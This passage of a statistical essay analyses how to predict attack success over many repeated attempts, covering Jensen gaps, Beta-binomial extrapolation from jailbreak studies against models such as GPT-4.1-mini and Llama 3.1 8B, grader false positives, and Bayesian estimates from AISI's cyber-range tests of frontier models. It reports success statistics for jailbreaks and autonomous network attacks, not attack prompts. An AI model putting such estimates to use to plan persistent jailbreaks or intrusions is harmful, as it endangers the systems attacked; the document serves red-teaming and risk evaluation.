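A test with ten attempts per target would hardly distinguish the plug-in estimate from Beta(1,99), and it would need many targets to distinguish either reliably from Beta(0.1,9.9). At 1,000 attempts, however, the plug-in estimate implies near-certain success, while the chance that every attempt fails is one in eleven under Beta(1,99) and better than even under Beta(0.1,9.9).

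The Jensen gap grows and then shrinks as the number of attempts increases. For Beta(1,99), it is 0.4 percentage points at 10 attempts, peaks at about 20 points near 250 attempts, and falls to 1 point at 10,000. For Beta(0.1,9.9), it peaks at about 67 points near 410 attempts but is still 50 points at 10,000 and 31 points at a million.

The next table shows the true average failure probability divided by the plug-in estimate. This ratio never falls as the number of attempts grows.

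| Attempts | Failure ratio, Beta(1,99) | Failure ratio, Beta(0.1,9.9) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.004 | 1.03 |
| 100 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| 1,000 | about 2,100 | about 14,500 |
| 10,000 | about 4×10^41 | about 2×10^43 |

Average failure falls more slowly than the plug-in estimate of failure whenever targets differ in p, the success rate shared by all attempts on a target, whether or not the rates follow a power law. Some share s of the targets must have rates at or below a value p₀ that is less than the mean μ. Average failure after k attempts is therefore at least s(1−p₀)^k, while the plug-in estimate is (1−μ)^k. The ratio of average failure to the estimate is at least s[(1−p₀)/(1−μ)]^k, which grows exponentially with k.

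The plug-in estimate's error of one percentage point at 10,000 attempts under Beta(1,99) is harmless if an analyst is multiplying the probability of eventual success by the damage from a breach. But the estimate can be far off if the analyst wants to know how many systems will survive. If 10,000 targets face 1,000 attempts each, the expected number left unbroken is less than half a target under the plug-in estimate, about 900 under Beta(1,99), and about 6,300 under Beta(0.1,9.9).

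### How many attempts an attacker needs

Risk analysts sometimes ask how many attempts give the attacker a 95% chance of success. With a fixed p, solving (1−p)^k = 0.05 gives k = ln 0.05 / ln(1−p), or about 298 attempts at p = 1%. If p instead varies across targets with a Beta(1,99) distribution, solving 99/(99+k) = 0.05 gives 1,881. With Beta(0.1,9.9), average failure is close to 1.25·k^(−0.1) at large k and reaches 5% only at roughly 10^14 attempts.

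| Probability of eventual success | Plug-in estimate at 1% | Beta(1,99) | Beta(0.1,9.9) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 69 | 99 | about 9,700 |
| 90% | 229 | 891 | about 95 billion |
| 95% | 298 | 1,881 | about 10^14 |
| 99% | 458 | 9,801 | about 10^21 |

At 1,000 attempts per second, 298 attempts would take less than a second and 10^14 about 3,000 years.

The differences are so large because halving the remaining failure probability takes a constant number of extra attempts at a fixed success rate (69 at 1%), but multiplies the total number of attempts under a power law. For a power law with exponent α, the multiplier is 2^(1/α), which is 2 for α = 1 and 1,024 for α = 0.1. With exponents in the range that Schaeffer and colleagues fitted to the harmful requests, it is about 4 for GPT-4o Mini and 15 for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

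The error is even larger when the average success rate is used to estimate the average number of attempts needed for a first success. For one target that number is 1/p, so an analyst who plugs in 1% expects 100 attempts. This estimate is too low because 1/p is convex. The average of 1/p over targets is infinite for both Beta distributions in the example, and for any Beta distribution with α of 1 or less. Under Beta(1,99), half of all campaigns succeed within 99 attempts, but a few last so long that the average is infinite.

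The attacker still breaks many targets quickly, so none of this makes the typical system safe. Under Beta(0.1,9.9), more than a fifth of targets are broken within 100 attempts. The huge numbers apply when the attacker wants to be nearly sure of breaking one particular target and couldn't choose it for its weakness.

### Targets that never give way

Neither Beta distribution includes immune targets. If some exist, the Jensen gap eventually approaches their share of all targets instead of zero. Suppose 10% of targets are immune and the rest follow Beta(1,89), which keeps the overall mean at 1%. The gap is then 17.4 percentage points at 1,000 attempts, 10.8 at 10,000 and 10.0 at a million. With 10% of targets immune, no number of attempts gives a 95% chance of success.

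Even 10,000 failed attempts don't show whether a target is immune. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) reanalysed public data that include 140 competitive-programming tasks, each of which Llama 3 70B had tried 10,000 times. The model never solved 87 of them. If those 87 have success rates of exactly zero, average failure across the 140 tasks is 71.3% after 1,000 attempts. A common statistical adjustment adds half a success and half a failure to each task's count, which gives the unsolved tasks a success rate of about 0.005% and lowers average failure to 67.8%.

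Whether these tasks have a success rate of zero or 0.005% therefore hardly matters at 1,000 attempts. At a million attempts, a rate of zero would keep average failure at 62% or more, while a rate of 0.005% would make success on every one of these tasks almost certain.

### Data that depart from a power law

Research published in 2026 has found several ways in which the measured curve can bend away from a power law. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, consider a population in which even the hardest target has a success rate above zero. They show that average failure then behaves like k^(−ν)·e^(−μk), where ν is the power-law exponent and e^(−μ) is the hardest target's chance of surviving one attempt. (Their μ is unrelated to the mean.)

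The exponential factor has little effect at first. If the hardest target has a success rate of 0.1%, the factor is 0.90 at 100 attempts and 0.00005 at 10,000. In their experiments, the curve for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model under attack clearly departed from a power law, while the curve for a stronger GPT model stayed close to one. This fits Schaeffer and colleagues' account of Llama 3 8B.

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, instead attributes the exponential ending to the limited size of the test set. The average failure rate over 400 requests combines 400 exponential curves, and eventually the hardest request accounts for nearly all of what remains. From then on, the average falls exponentially, even if failure across the wider population of requests follows a slower law. When Biroli computed the curve for smaller random subsets of requests, the exponential ending came earlier.

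In a random sample of 100 targets from Beta(1,99), the hardest target has, on average, a success rate of about 0.01% per attempt. After roughly 10,000 attempts, that target accounts for most of the remaining average failure rate, so the sample's curve falls exponentially even though the population's curve keeps following a power law. An exponential ending in a benchmark may therefore be a poor guide to other targets. It does describe the population if the benchmark includes every target, for example if an organisation runs 40 systems and the tester has tried all 40.

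Biroli also disputes the power law before the exponential ending begins. If the exponent were fixed, the curve would have the same slope everywhere on logarithmic axes. But in tests of open Qwen models against 400 harmful requests, the measured slope rose from 0.1 at 2 attempts to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 attempts. A log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of p follows a bell curve, would produce this steady rise because its density falls faster than any power of p as p approaches zero.

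The absolute success rates in that study depend heavily on which automated judge labels answers as harmful. A human audit of one model's answers found that only 14% of those flagged by the main judge were harmful, compared with 79% of those flagged by a stricter judge. The slope kept rising under the stricter judge too, so the main judge's leniency alone doesn't seem to explain the bend.

### Extrapolating beyond the measured attempts

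If the slope keeps rising, a power law fitted to early attempts predicts too many survivors later and therefore understates the attacker's eventual success. Biroli fitted several statistical models to the first 100 attempts and compared their predictions with results up to 10,000 attempts. The power law's predictions differed from measured survival by a factor of 1.4 to 20, depending on the AI model and the judge. A Beta model like that of Feng and colleagues was off by a factor of 1.3 to 1.9, and the log-normal model by at most about 1.2.

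This result comes from one attack setting with medium-sized open models, and Beta models don't always overestimate the remaining failure. Singh and Singh found a large error in the other direction on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Llama 3 70B solved each of 126 problems in more than 20% of attempts, but solved the remaining one in only 13 of 10,000 attempts. That problem accounts for almost all the failure left at 1,000 attempts. A Beta distribution fitted to simulated results with few attempts per problem underestimated the remaining failure by a factor of at least 85 (using the half-success adjustment), because the results on the other 126 problems gave no evidence of such an outlier.

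A better curve-fitting method can't fully solve this. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest estimating the exponent from the distribution of single-attempt success rates instead of extending the average curve. In their tests, this cut the relative error about tenfold. But those tests used synthetic data that followed a true power law, so they don't show how the method performs when the slope keeps changing.

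Singh and Singh prove more generally that if a tester makes n attempts on each randomly drawn target and records only the number of successes, the results determine the averages of p, p² and so on up to p^n, and nothing else about the distribution of p. These averages are enough to calculate average failure for any number of attempts up to n. For more than n attempts, a range of answers fits the results equally well, except in special cases. With n = 1, the tester knows only the mean of p, which gives the very wide range worked out earlier.

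Two different distributions of success rates can produce exactly the same results in tests with 64 attempts per target, even with a million targets. In one, success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and average failure after k attempts is 1/(k+1). In the other, only a limited number of rates occur, all above zero, and average failure eventually falls exponentially.

The size of this uncertainty varies widely. Singh and Singh used the public 10,000-attempt data to work out what a tester could learn from 16 attempts per item with an unlimited supply of items. Depending on the model and the problem set, the highest failure probability at 1,000 attempts that fit the results was between 1.5 and more than 2,600 times the lowest. With 64 attempts per item, the range for the two sets of mathematics results narrowed to about 3%. A real test would leave more uncertainty because its limited number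 of items adds noise. Testing more items reduces that noise, but narrowing the remaining range requires more attempts per item.

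## Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

The pooled rate overstates eventual success because it leaves out the differences between targets. Estimating p separately for each target keeps those differences, but it understates the risk when n, the number of test attempts on each target, is small compared with the number of attempts the attacker can make. To calculate this estimate, the tester divides each target's successes by n, puts each result into the repeated-attempt formula and averages the answers.

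### Why noisy estimates come out too low

Suppose a target's true success rate is 0.5% and a tester tries it 100 times. The chance that all 100 attempts fail is 0.995^100, or about 61%. If they do, the estimated rate is zero, and the formula gives a zero chance of eventual success for any number of attempts. At the true rate, an attacker with 1,000 attempts has a 99.3% chance of succeeding at least once.

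In the other 39% of tests, at least one attempt succeeds, so the estimated rate is at least 1%, which makes success within 1,000 attempts look practically certain. The table shows the average estimate over all possible results of the 100 trials.

| Attempt budget | True chance at p = 0.5% | Average estimate from 100 trials |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 4.9% | 4.7% |
| 100 | 39.4% | 27.2% |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 39.4% |
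| 10,000 | about 100% | 39.4% |

Jensen's inequality also explains this error. If c is the number of successes, the estimated rate is p̂ = c/n. Over many repetitions of the test, p̂ averages exactly p, but 1−(1−p̂)^k is concave in p̂, so its average is below 1−(1−p)^k for any k above 1. With per-target rates, the error comes from treating noise as real differences between targets, whereas with the pooled rate it comes from leaving out real differences.

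The variance of p̂ is p(1−p)/n. Putting this into the earlier approximation for the Jensen gap gives

shortfall ≈ k(k−1)·p(1−p)^(k−1) / (2n).

In the example, this gives 0.22 percentage points at 10 attempts, close to the true 0.21. As long as the shortfall is small, doubling the number of trials halves it.

A target with no recorded successes contributes zero to the average, so the estimate cannot exceed the share of targets that the tester broke at least once. With 100 trials per target, the estimate for 1,000 attempts almost equals the share already broken in those 100 trials, because even one success in 100 gives a target an estimated 99.996% chance of being broken within 1,000 attempts.

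### An unbiased estimate, for up to n attempts

The warning about this bias goes back at least to Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. They were measuring how often Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs, solved a problem within k tries. They noted that 1−(1−p̂)^k is tempting but biased, and used this instead:

1 − C(n−c,k)/C(n,k),

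where C(a,b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k attempts, drawn from the n recorded ones, that contain no success. Each set is itself a fair run of k attempts, so over many tests the estimate averages exactly the true probability. Chen and colleagues generated 200 programs per problem and used the estimator for k up to 100.

For a target with one success in 100 trials, the estimator gives k/100 for k attempts, which is 10% for 10 attempts, 50% for 50 and 100% for 100. The per-target formula gives 9.6%, 39.5% and 63.4%. The 100% estimate is too high for that target, but targets with no successes get 0%, which is too low, and the errors cancel on average. If p = 0.5% for every target, about 39.4% of targets would get an estimate of 100% for 100 attempts and the rest would get 0%, so the average estimate would match the true probability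 of 39.4%.

The choice between the two estimates matters little when the tester has many more trials than the attacker has attempts. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) shows that they converge as the number of trials, n, grows and the number of attempts, k, stays fixed. For example, with 5 successes in 1,000 trials, the two estimates for 10 attempts are 4.91% and 4.89%.

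The estimator works only if k is no larger than n, and no other formula can remove that limit. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) explains that this follows from a theorem of Kolmogorov's. The average of any estimate based on n trials is a polynomial in p of degree at most n, but 1−(1−p)^k has degree k, so the two can't be equal for every p if k exceeds n. To predict 1,000 attempts from 100, a tester has to assume something about how success rates are distributed across targets.

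### Twelve predictions checked at 1,000 attempts

Feng and colleagues tested one such assumption, that success rates follow a Beta distribution. They used 159 harmful requests and all 12 combinations of three automated attack methods, two target models (OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B) and two automated judges. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the share of requests on which at least one of 1,000 attempts would succeed, then compared the predictions with measured results.

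The per-target estimate was off by 12.04 percentage points on average, and the paper's method by 1.66. These are the averages of the 12 errors the paper lists individually. Its introduction instead gives 1.25 for its own method, and a later summary gives 9.4 for the per-target estimate and 1.8 for the paper's method. The per-target estimate was too low in 11 of the 12 combinations. In the other, both the estimate and the measured share were 100%.

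The next table shows five combinations. The pooled column gives lower bounds worked out from the per-target estimates, which, as explained above, are practically the shares of requests broken within 100 attempts. Every broken request had at least one success in 100 attempts, so if 63.4% of requests were broken, the pooled rate is at least 0.63%.

| Attack, model and judge | Measured at 1,000 | Per-target estimate | Pooled rate plugged in | Beta-binomial method |
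| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ADV-LLM, GPT-4.1-mini, HarmBench classifier | 75.2% | 63.4% | at least 99.8% | 74.3% |
| ADV-LLM, GPT-4.1-mini, LLM classifier | 72.2% | 58.9% | at least 99.7% | 70.0% |
| Text augmentation, GPT-4.1-mini, LLM classifier | 88.6% | 67.0% | at least 99.9% | 82.5% |
| Text augmentation, Llama 3.1 8B, LLM classifier | 88.0% | 65.4% | at least 99.9% | 88.9% |
| Jailbreak-R1, Llama 3.1 8B, LLM classifier | 92.7% | 73.3% | at least 99.9% | 90.6% |

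In the first row, the per-target estimate is 12 points too low and the pooled estimate is about 25 points too high. Over all 12 combinations, the pooled rate would have been off by about 8 points on average, less than the per-target estimate. This is mostly luck. In half the combinations, the attack had succeeded on more than 95% of requests by 1,000 attempts, so a prediction of nearly 100% couldn't be far wrong.

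The Beta-binomial method does better because it separates real differences from noise. The variance of the estimated rates has two parts:

Var(p̂) = Var(p) + (average of p(1−p))/n.

Success counts vary between targets because the targets really differ and because n trials give only a noisy estimate of each target's success rate. Per-target rates reflect both sources of variation, which the pooled rate leaves out. If 100 targets all have a true success rate p of 0.5% per attempt, then in 100 trials each, about 61 will show no successes, 30 will show one and 8 will show two. Per-target rates would make those 61 look immune, though they are identical to the rest. A Beta-binomial fit finds the distribution of p that makes the full set of counts most probable. Here it would place all the targets near 0.5%, because chance alone explains the differences.

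Feng and colleagues take only the Beta distribution's first parameter, α, from the fit. Under a Beta distribution, the average failure rate after k attempts falls roughly as k^(−α), so they multiply the measured failure rate at 100 attempts by (100/1,000)^α to predict the rate at 1,000. In the first row of the table, 36.6% of requests were still unbroken after 100 attempts. The published prediction is that about 70% of those, or 25.7% of the total, would remain unbroken after 1,000 attempts, which implies an α of about 0.15. The measured figure was 24.8%.

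The method also worked with far fewer trials. For one combination, ten attempts per request gave a prediction of 93.1% for 50 attempts. The measured rate was 93.3%, and the per-target estimate was 70.6%. Fitting on 40 requests instead of 159 raised the average error at 1,000 attempts from 1.7 to 2.9 points. Predictions were less accurate when some requests had many more trials than others. With an average of 50 trials, the predicted success of text augmentation against GPT-4.1-mini at 200 attempts was 78.3% under one judge, while the measured rate was 83.3%. The per-target estimate was even less accurate, at 63.3%.

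These experiments also show that single-attempt success rates can rank attacks in the wrong order for repeated attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, text augmentation had a lower single-attempt rate than ADV-LLM but had overtaken it by 15 attempts. At 1,000 attempts, under the same judge, text augmentation succeeded on 92.6% of requests, compared with 75.2% for ADV-LLM.

### Where to spend the trials

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, tested a similar Beta-binomial fit against data with 10,000 attempts per item. It predicted at least as accurately as earlier methods in every case they tried. They object to one of those methods, drawing a straight line through the success curve on logarithmic axes, because the points on the curve all come from the same attempts, so they aren't independent, and because the points differ in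 precision.

They also worked out how to divide a fixed number of trials between targets. To make the per-target estimate as precise as possible, the number of trials on a target should be proportional to

√[p(1−p)^(2k−1)].

A target should get the most trials when its success rate p is 1/(2k), which is 0.05% for a budget of k = 1,000 attempts. It should get about 3,000 times as many trials as a target with p = 1%. The tester already knows that 1,000 attempts will almost certainly succeed against the 1% target, so more trials on it add almost no information.

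The tester doesn't know each target's p in advance, so Kazdan and colleagues send each new attempt to the target that has looked hardest so far. In simulations, this strategy helped most when a few very hard targets sat among many easy ones, as in the mathematics data where Singh and Singh found a single outlier. On real data, Kazdan and colleagues couldn't clearly separate the benefit of the strategy from the benefit of the fit. Their model also assumes that p stays fixed for each target, which excludes attackers who learn from earlier failures.

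A fitted distribution isn't always the best choice. In *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) compared estimators, including a fitted mixture of up to four Beta distributions, on 104 combinations of model and benchmark, with 80 recorded trials per task. When the number of trials was at least k, Chen and colleagues' estimator was more accurate in all six of their comparisons. They recommend the fitted mixture only when k is greater than the number of trials.

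With few targets, even a good fit leaves a lot of uncertainty. Tironi and colleagues' 95% intervals for 60 attempts were 25 to 30 percentage points wide on a set of 30 mathematics problems with five trials each. The intervals contained the reference value for all 20 models, but they depend on the Beta mixture being the right kind of distribution. Biroli's tests show that this assumption can fail at 10,000 attempts.

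### False positives at large budgets

All these methods assume that the tester can recognise a success. An automated grader, often another language model, usually makes that judgement. If the grader wrongly counts a harmless answer as a success with probability f, independently each time, it will record at least one success in k attempts on a completely immune target with probability 1−(1−f)^k. With f = 0.1%, that probability is 9.5% for 100 attempts, 63% for 1,000 and nearly 100% for 10,000.

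A grader that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000 would look excellent in most checks of individual answers. Biroli's results suggest that real graders can be much worse. One grader flagged 4.4% of answers, and a stricter one flagged 0.3% of the same answers. The human audit mentioned earlier upheld 14% of the first grader's flags and 79% of the second's. If those shares are representative, the graders' false-positive rates are about 3.8% and 0.06%. If these errors were spread evenly over immune targets, the first grader would wrongly record a success on 98% of them within 100 attempts, and the second on nearly half within 1,000.

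Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) show in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* how much the measured success rate can depend on the grader. They sent 50 harmful requests, unchanged, to Llama 2 7B, an older Meta model, and generated 100 answers to each. A keyword check, which counts any answer without a listed refusal phrase as a success, gave a success rate of 100%. A trained classifier gave 80%, and a language model following stricter written criteria gave 50%. One of the researchers read the answers and informally estimated the rate at about 42%.

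Part of this drop comes from different definitions of success, because an incoherent answer that contains no refusal passes a keyword check. But a low error rate in the stricter grader could explain the last step, from 50% to 42%. If the manual estimate is right and the stricter grader missed no real successes, it wrongly counted 4 of the 29 requests on which every attempt failed as successes. A false-positive rate of 0.15% per answer would be enough to cause those errors. At 1,000 answers per request, the same rate would raise the apparent success rate to about 87%, even if the model still gave no harmful answer to any of those 29 requests.

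Repeated sampling still found a real weakness. In a separate test with one answer per request, none of the three graders recorded a success on any of the 50 requests. A per-target estimate based on those results would have predicted a 0% success rate at 100 attempts, but the manual estimate was about 42%.

The 63% figure is also a plug-in estimate, with f in place of p. If the grader's mistakes cluster on certain requests, an average false-positive rate of 0.1% will produce false successes on fewer than 63% of immune targets in 1,000 attempts. Clustering also makes regrading less effective at removing the mistakes. According to *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), if one judge wrongly accepts an answer, the same judge will probably accept it again on a second check, and so will different judges.

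The more attempts a success takes, the more reason there is to doubt it. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) shows that, for mathematics problems, an accepted answer is more likely to be wrong if it took more attempts to get. Suppose a grader wrongly flags 0.1% of failed attempts as successes. On a target where it flags one answer in 100, about 10% of the flags are false. That share rises to half where it flags one in 500, and to all of them where it flags one in 1,000.

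Researchers disagree about how much of the measured benefit of repeated attacks remains after correcting for false positives. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an attack that relied on repeated sampling looked best in one comparison but became the worst after correction. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) found that repeated sampling remained highly effective and was often less affected by false positives than a single attempt. Most of its successful runs contained several flagged answers, so at least one was likely to have been flagged correctly.

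*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flags per target before counting a success. With f = 0.1% and 1,000 attempts, requiring five flags instead of one would cut false successes on immune targets from 63% to about 0.4%. It would still catch 98% of targets with a true rate of 1%, but only about 5% of those with a true rate of 0.1%. An attacker with 1,000 attempts would break targets in that last group 63% of the time. For targets with only a few flags, someone has to read the flagged answers.

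Better extrapolation doesn't correct grader errors, because a Beta-binomial fit treats every flag as a success. If all the targets were immune and the grader had a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the fit would estimate p at about 0.1% and predict about 63% success at 1,000 attempts. A test with the same grader would then appear to confirm the prediction. Feng and colleagues' measured results also depend on automated judges. For text augmentation against Llama 3.1 8B, the measured success rate at 1,000 attempts was 97.6% under one judge and 88.0% under the other. That 9.6-point difference is nearly six times the average error of their method.

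## Estimating the risk from ten trials, or from no successes at all

The plug-in estimate can be wrong even with a single target. The attack's success rate against that target may be fixed, but a tester who can run only ten trials knows it very roughly, and the outcome of every later attempt depends on that rate.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, is often in this position. It built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones", where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish all 32 steps. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026 and averaged 22 steps over all ten.

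Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that an attempt of that length cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. That cost helps explain why testers stop at ten attempts.

Several models have finished the network since. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer checkpoint also finished "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 attempts, a second network that no model had finished before. Over the summer, AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment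 of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives 1 completion in 10 for Kimi K3 and 7 in 10 for the best model tested by then.

### From three successes to a prediction

To predict further attempts, start with a prior, a distribution that describes what the analyst believes about p before seeing any results. Bayes' rule then combines the prior with the results to give the posterior distribution. For s successes in n independent attempts,

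posterior density of p ∝ prior density × p^s (1−p)^(n−s).

The simplest prior is uniform, which treats every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After s successes in n trials, the posterior is Beta(s+1, n−s+1). For 3 successes in 10, this is Beta(4,8), with a mean of 33.3%. p is still very uncertain, with 95% of the posterior probability between 11% and 61%.

The predictive probability of eventual success is the repeated-attempt formula averaged over the posterior:

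predictive probability = ∫ [1−(1−p)^k] × (posterior density of p) dp.

Whether an analyst should average over ignorance like this at all is disputed, and the question returns with paired safeguards. For ten further attempts, the closed form for the Beta distribution gives the chance that all of them fail:

B(4,18)/B(4,8) = (8×9×10×11)/(18×19×20×21) = 5.5%.

The predictive probability of at least one success is therefore 94.5%. Plugging in the posterior mean gives 98.3%, and plugging in the raw rate of 30% gives 97.2%. The differences between these figures are too small to matter for most purposes. The corresponding chances of total failure, 5.5%, 1.7% and 2.8%, differ more in relative terms, and using the posterior mean understates the chance of ten straight failures by a factor of about three.

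The difference comes from the low end of the posterior. There is only a 16% chance that p is below 20%, but those low values account for 63% of the chance that all ten attempts fail.

The next table applies the same calculation to other results on The Last Ones. Claude Opus 4.6 also made ten attempts and completed none, though it averaged 16 steps.

| Model | Completed | All ten fail, raw rate plugged in | All ten fail, posterior mean plugged in | All ten fail, predictive |
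| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 100% | 41.9% | 52.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 34.9% | 16.2% | 26.2% |
| Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | 2.8% | 1.7% | 5.5% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 0.010% | 0.016% | 0.28% |
| Best model tested by August | 7 of 10 | 0.0006% | 0.0017% | 0.081% |

Using the posterior mean as the success rate always makes total failure look too unlikely, by Jensen's inequality. Using the raw rate can err in either direction. For Kimi K3, the raw rate of 10% is far enough below the posterior mean of 16.7% to more than cancel the Jensen gap, so using it understates the attacker's chances.

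More trials shrink the error quickly. If the April model had succeeded in 30 of 100 attempts instead of 3 of 10, the predictive chance of ten further failures would be 3.2%, compared with 2.7% using the posterior mean.

### A hundred failures

Suppose a tester has made 100 attempts on one target and all of them failed. The raw success rate is zero, so the formula gives a 0% chance that an attacker will succeed within the next 100 attempts.

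A uniform prior gives 49.8%, which can be derived without an integral. Each attempt can be treated as a random number between 0 and 1 that counts as a success if it falls below p. Under a uniform prior, p is another such number. The first 100 attempts all fail only if p is the lowest of 101 numbers, which has probability 1/101. All 200 fail only if p is the lowest of 201, which has probability 1/201. Given that the first 100 failed, the next 100 therefore also fail with probability 101/201, or 50.2%, leaving a 49.8% chance of at least one success.

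After n failures and no successes, the chance of at least one success in k more attempts is k/(n+k+1). If the attacker gets as many attempts as the tester made, this chance is close to one half, whether that number is 100 or 100,000.

The posterior mean here is 1/102, and plugging it in gives 62.7%, which is 13 percentage points too high. Some analysts instead use a 95% upper confidence limit, which gives a cautious bound but a poor estimate. After n failures, the limit is about 3/n (2.95% for 100 failures). Putting it into the formula for another 100 attempts gives exactly 95%, as it does for any n when the number of further attempts, k, equals n.

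The choice of prior makes an even larger difference. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(½,½), is another common default, and statisticians like it because it leads to the same conclusions whether they work with p or with the odds of success. It gives more weight than the uniform prior to values of p near 0 and 1. After 100 failures, it gives a 29.2% probability of success within the next 100 attempts. Plugging in its posterior mean instead gives 39.1%. Switching from the uniform prior to the Jeffreys prior lowers the answer by 21 points, while the Jensen gap is 13 points under the uniform prior and 10 under the Jeffreys prior.

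Neither default prior describes a well-defended system. The chance that p is below 0.1% is only 0.1% under the uniform prior and 2% under the Jeffreys prior. An analyst who doesn't know p's order of magnitude might prefer a log-uniform prior, which gives each tenfold range the same probability. Under a log-uniform prior from one in a million to 1, the chance that p is below 0.1% is 50%.

| Further attempts after 100 failures | Uniform prior | Jeffreys prior | Log-uniform prior |
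| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 9.0% | 4.6% | 1.1% |
| 100 | 49.8% | 29.2% | 8.0% |
| 1,000 | 90.8% | 69.8% | 27.7% |
| 10,000 | 99.0% | 90.0% | 53.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.99% | 99.0% | 97.5% |

A hundred failures rule out high values of p, but they are almost as likely when p is 0.1% as when it is 0.001%, so the probability of each value still depends on the prior. A single success would make the prior matter much less. After 1 success in 100 attempts, the three priors give probabilities of 75%, 65% and 50% for at least one success in the next 100. After 3 successes in 10, as for Mythos Preview in April, they give 94.5%, 93.2% and 89.5% for at least one success in the next ten.

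Stopping a test early when no attack has succeeded is risky because a single success matters so much. AISI has released a tool that ends a test once the estimate is precise enough, and in trials on public benchmarks it cut the number of planned runs by 57% to 97%. According to AISI's *Optimal stopping*, the tool requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%, because a rare success may be what the test is meant to find.

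A zero count supports these calculations only if all the attempts were on the same target. In another part of the Kimi K3 assessment, the model tried to develop exploits for 41 different software vulnerabilities. It never achieved the most severe outcome, which was running code of the attacker's choice. The leading models did so on an average of 20. With a uniform prior, 0 in 41 gives a 2.3% chance of success on one more vulnerability of the same kind. It is much weaker evidence about 1,000 attempts on a single vulnerability, because the chance that one of those succeeds depends on how success rates vary between vulnerabilities.

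### When p might be exactly zero

All three priors rule out immunity, so the chance of eventual success approaches 100% as the number of attempts grows. But some attacks cannot work on some targets, for example because the software they exploit isn't installed.

If the analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that the target is immune and otherwise uses the uniform prior, 100 failures raise the chance of immunity to 101/102, or 99.0%. This is because an immune target always produces 100 failures, while a target with a uniformly distributed p produces them with probability 1/101. The chance of at least one success in the next 100 attempts is then 0.49%, compared with 49.8% under the uniform prior alone. Even with unlimited attempts, it cannot exceed 0.98%.

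Even a weak belief in immunity changes the answer. If the prior chance of immunity is 10%, the predicted chance of at least one success in the next 100 attempts is 4.1%. If the prior chance is 1%, the prediction is 24.6%, about half the original figure.

The effect is this strong because, under the uniform prior, 100 failures are very surprising unless the target is immune. They are less surprising under the Jeffreys prior, which puts more weight on low success rates. With the Jeffreys prior and a 50% prior chance of immunity, the probability of a success in the next 100 attempts is 1.6%, about three times the figure from the uniform prior. Without the possibility of immunity, the Jeffreys prior gave a lower figure than the uniform prior.

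A single success shows that the target isn't immune. If the 101st attempt succeeded, the analyst with the 50% prior would have to raise the estimate for the next 100 attempts from 0.49% to about 75%. The same reasoning rules out a p of zero for Mythos Preview and The Last Ones.

A run of failures may also mean that the test itself made success impossible, but this explanation raises the estimated risk. Suppose the analyst uses a uniform prior but allows a 5% chance that something in the setup, such as too short a time limit, blocked every attempt. After 100 failures, the chance that the test was faulty rises to 84%. Failures in a faulty test carry no information about p, so the predictive probability that at least one of a real attacker's 100 attempts succeeds rises from 49.8% to 91%.

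So the same 100 failures can support an estimate of 0.5% if the analyst suspects that the target is immune, or 91% if the analyst suspects that the test is broken. Repeating the same test won't show which suspicion is right, but checking the setup might, for instance by running the test on a target known to be vulnerable.

In practice, a test can miss successes because it limits computation. AISI caps its shorter cyber tasks at 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time. Under that cap, GPT-5.5 had a 100% success rate on five of the six longest tasks. Without the cap, it also solved the sixth on every attempt.

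### From the test range to a real network

Even a precise value of p from The Last Ones would be the success rate of one model on one simulated network under one set of rules, so it is unclear how much it would tell us about a real attacker.

The range is easier to attack than most real networks. It has no active defenders or defensive software, the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers built in a path to full control. The model also starts with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to get. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself, but says it can't tell whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

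Tests by the security company Irregular point to a similar gap. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's model had an average success rate of 100% in simulated network attacks, but that these capabilities did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

Alarms also undermine the assumption that attempts are independent. Each of the ten runs on the range starts fresh on an identical network, but a real company that notices the first attempt may close the route it used, block the attacker or disconnect the machine, which lowers p for the second attempt.

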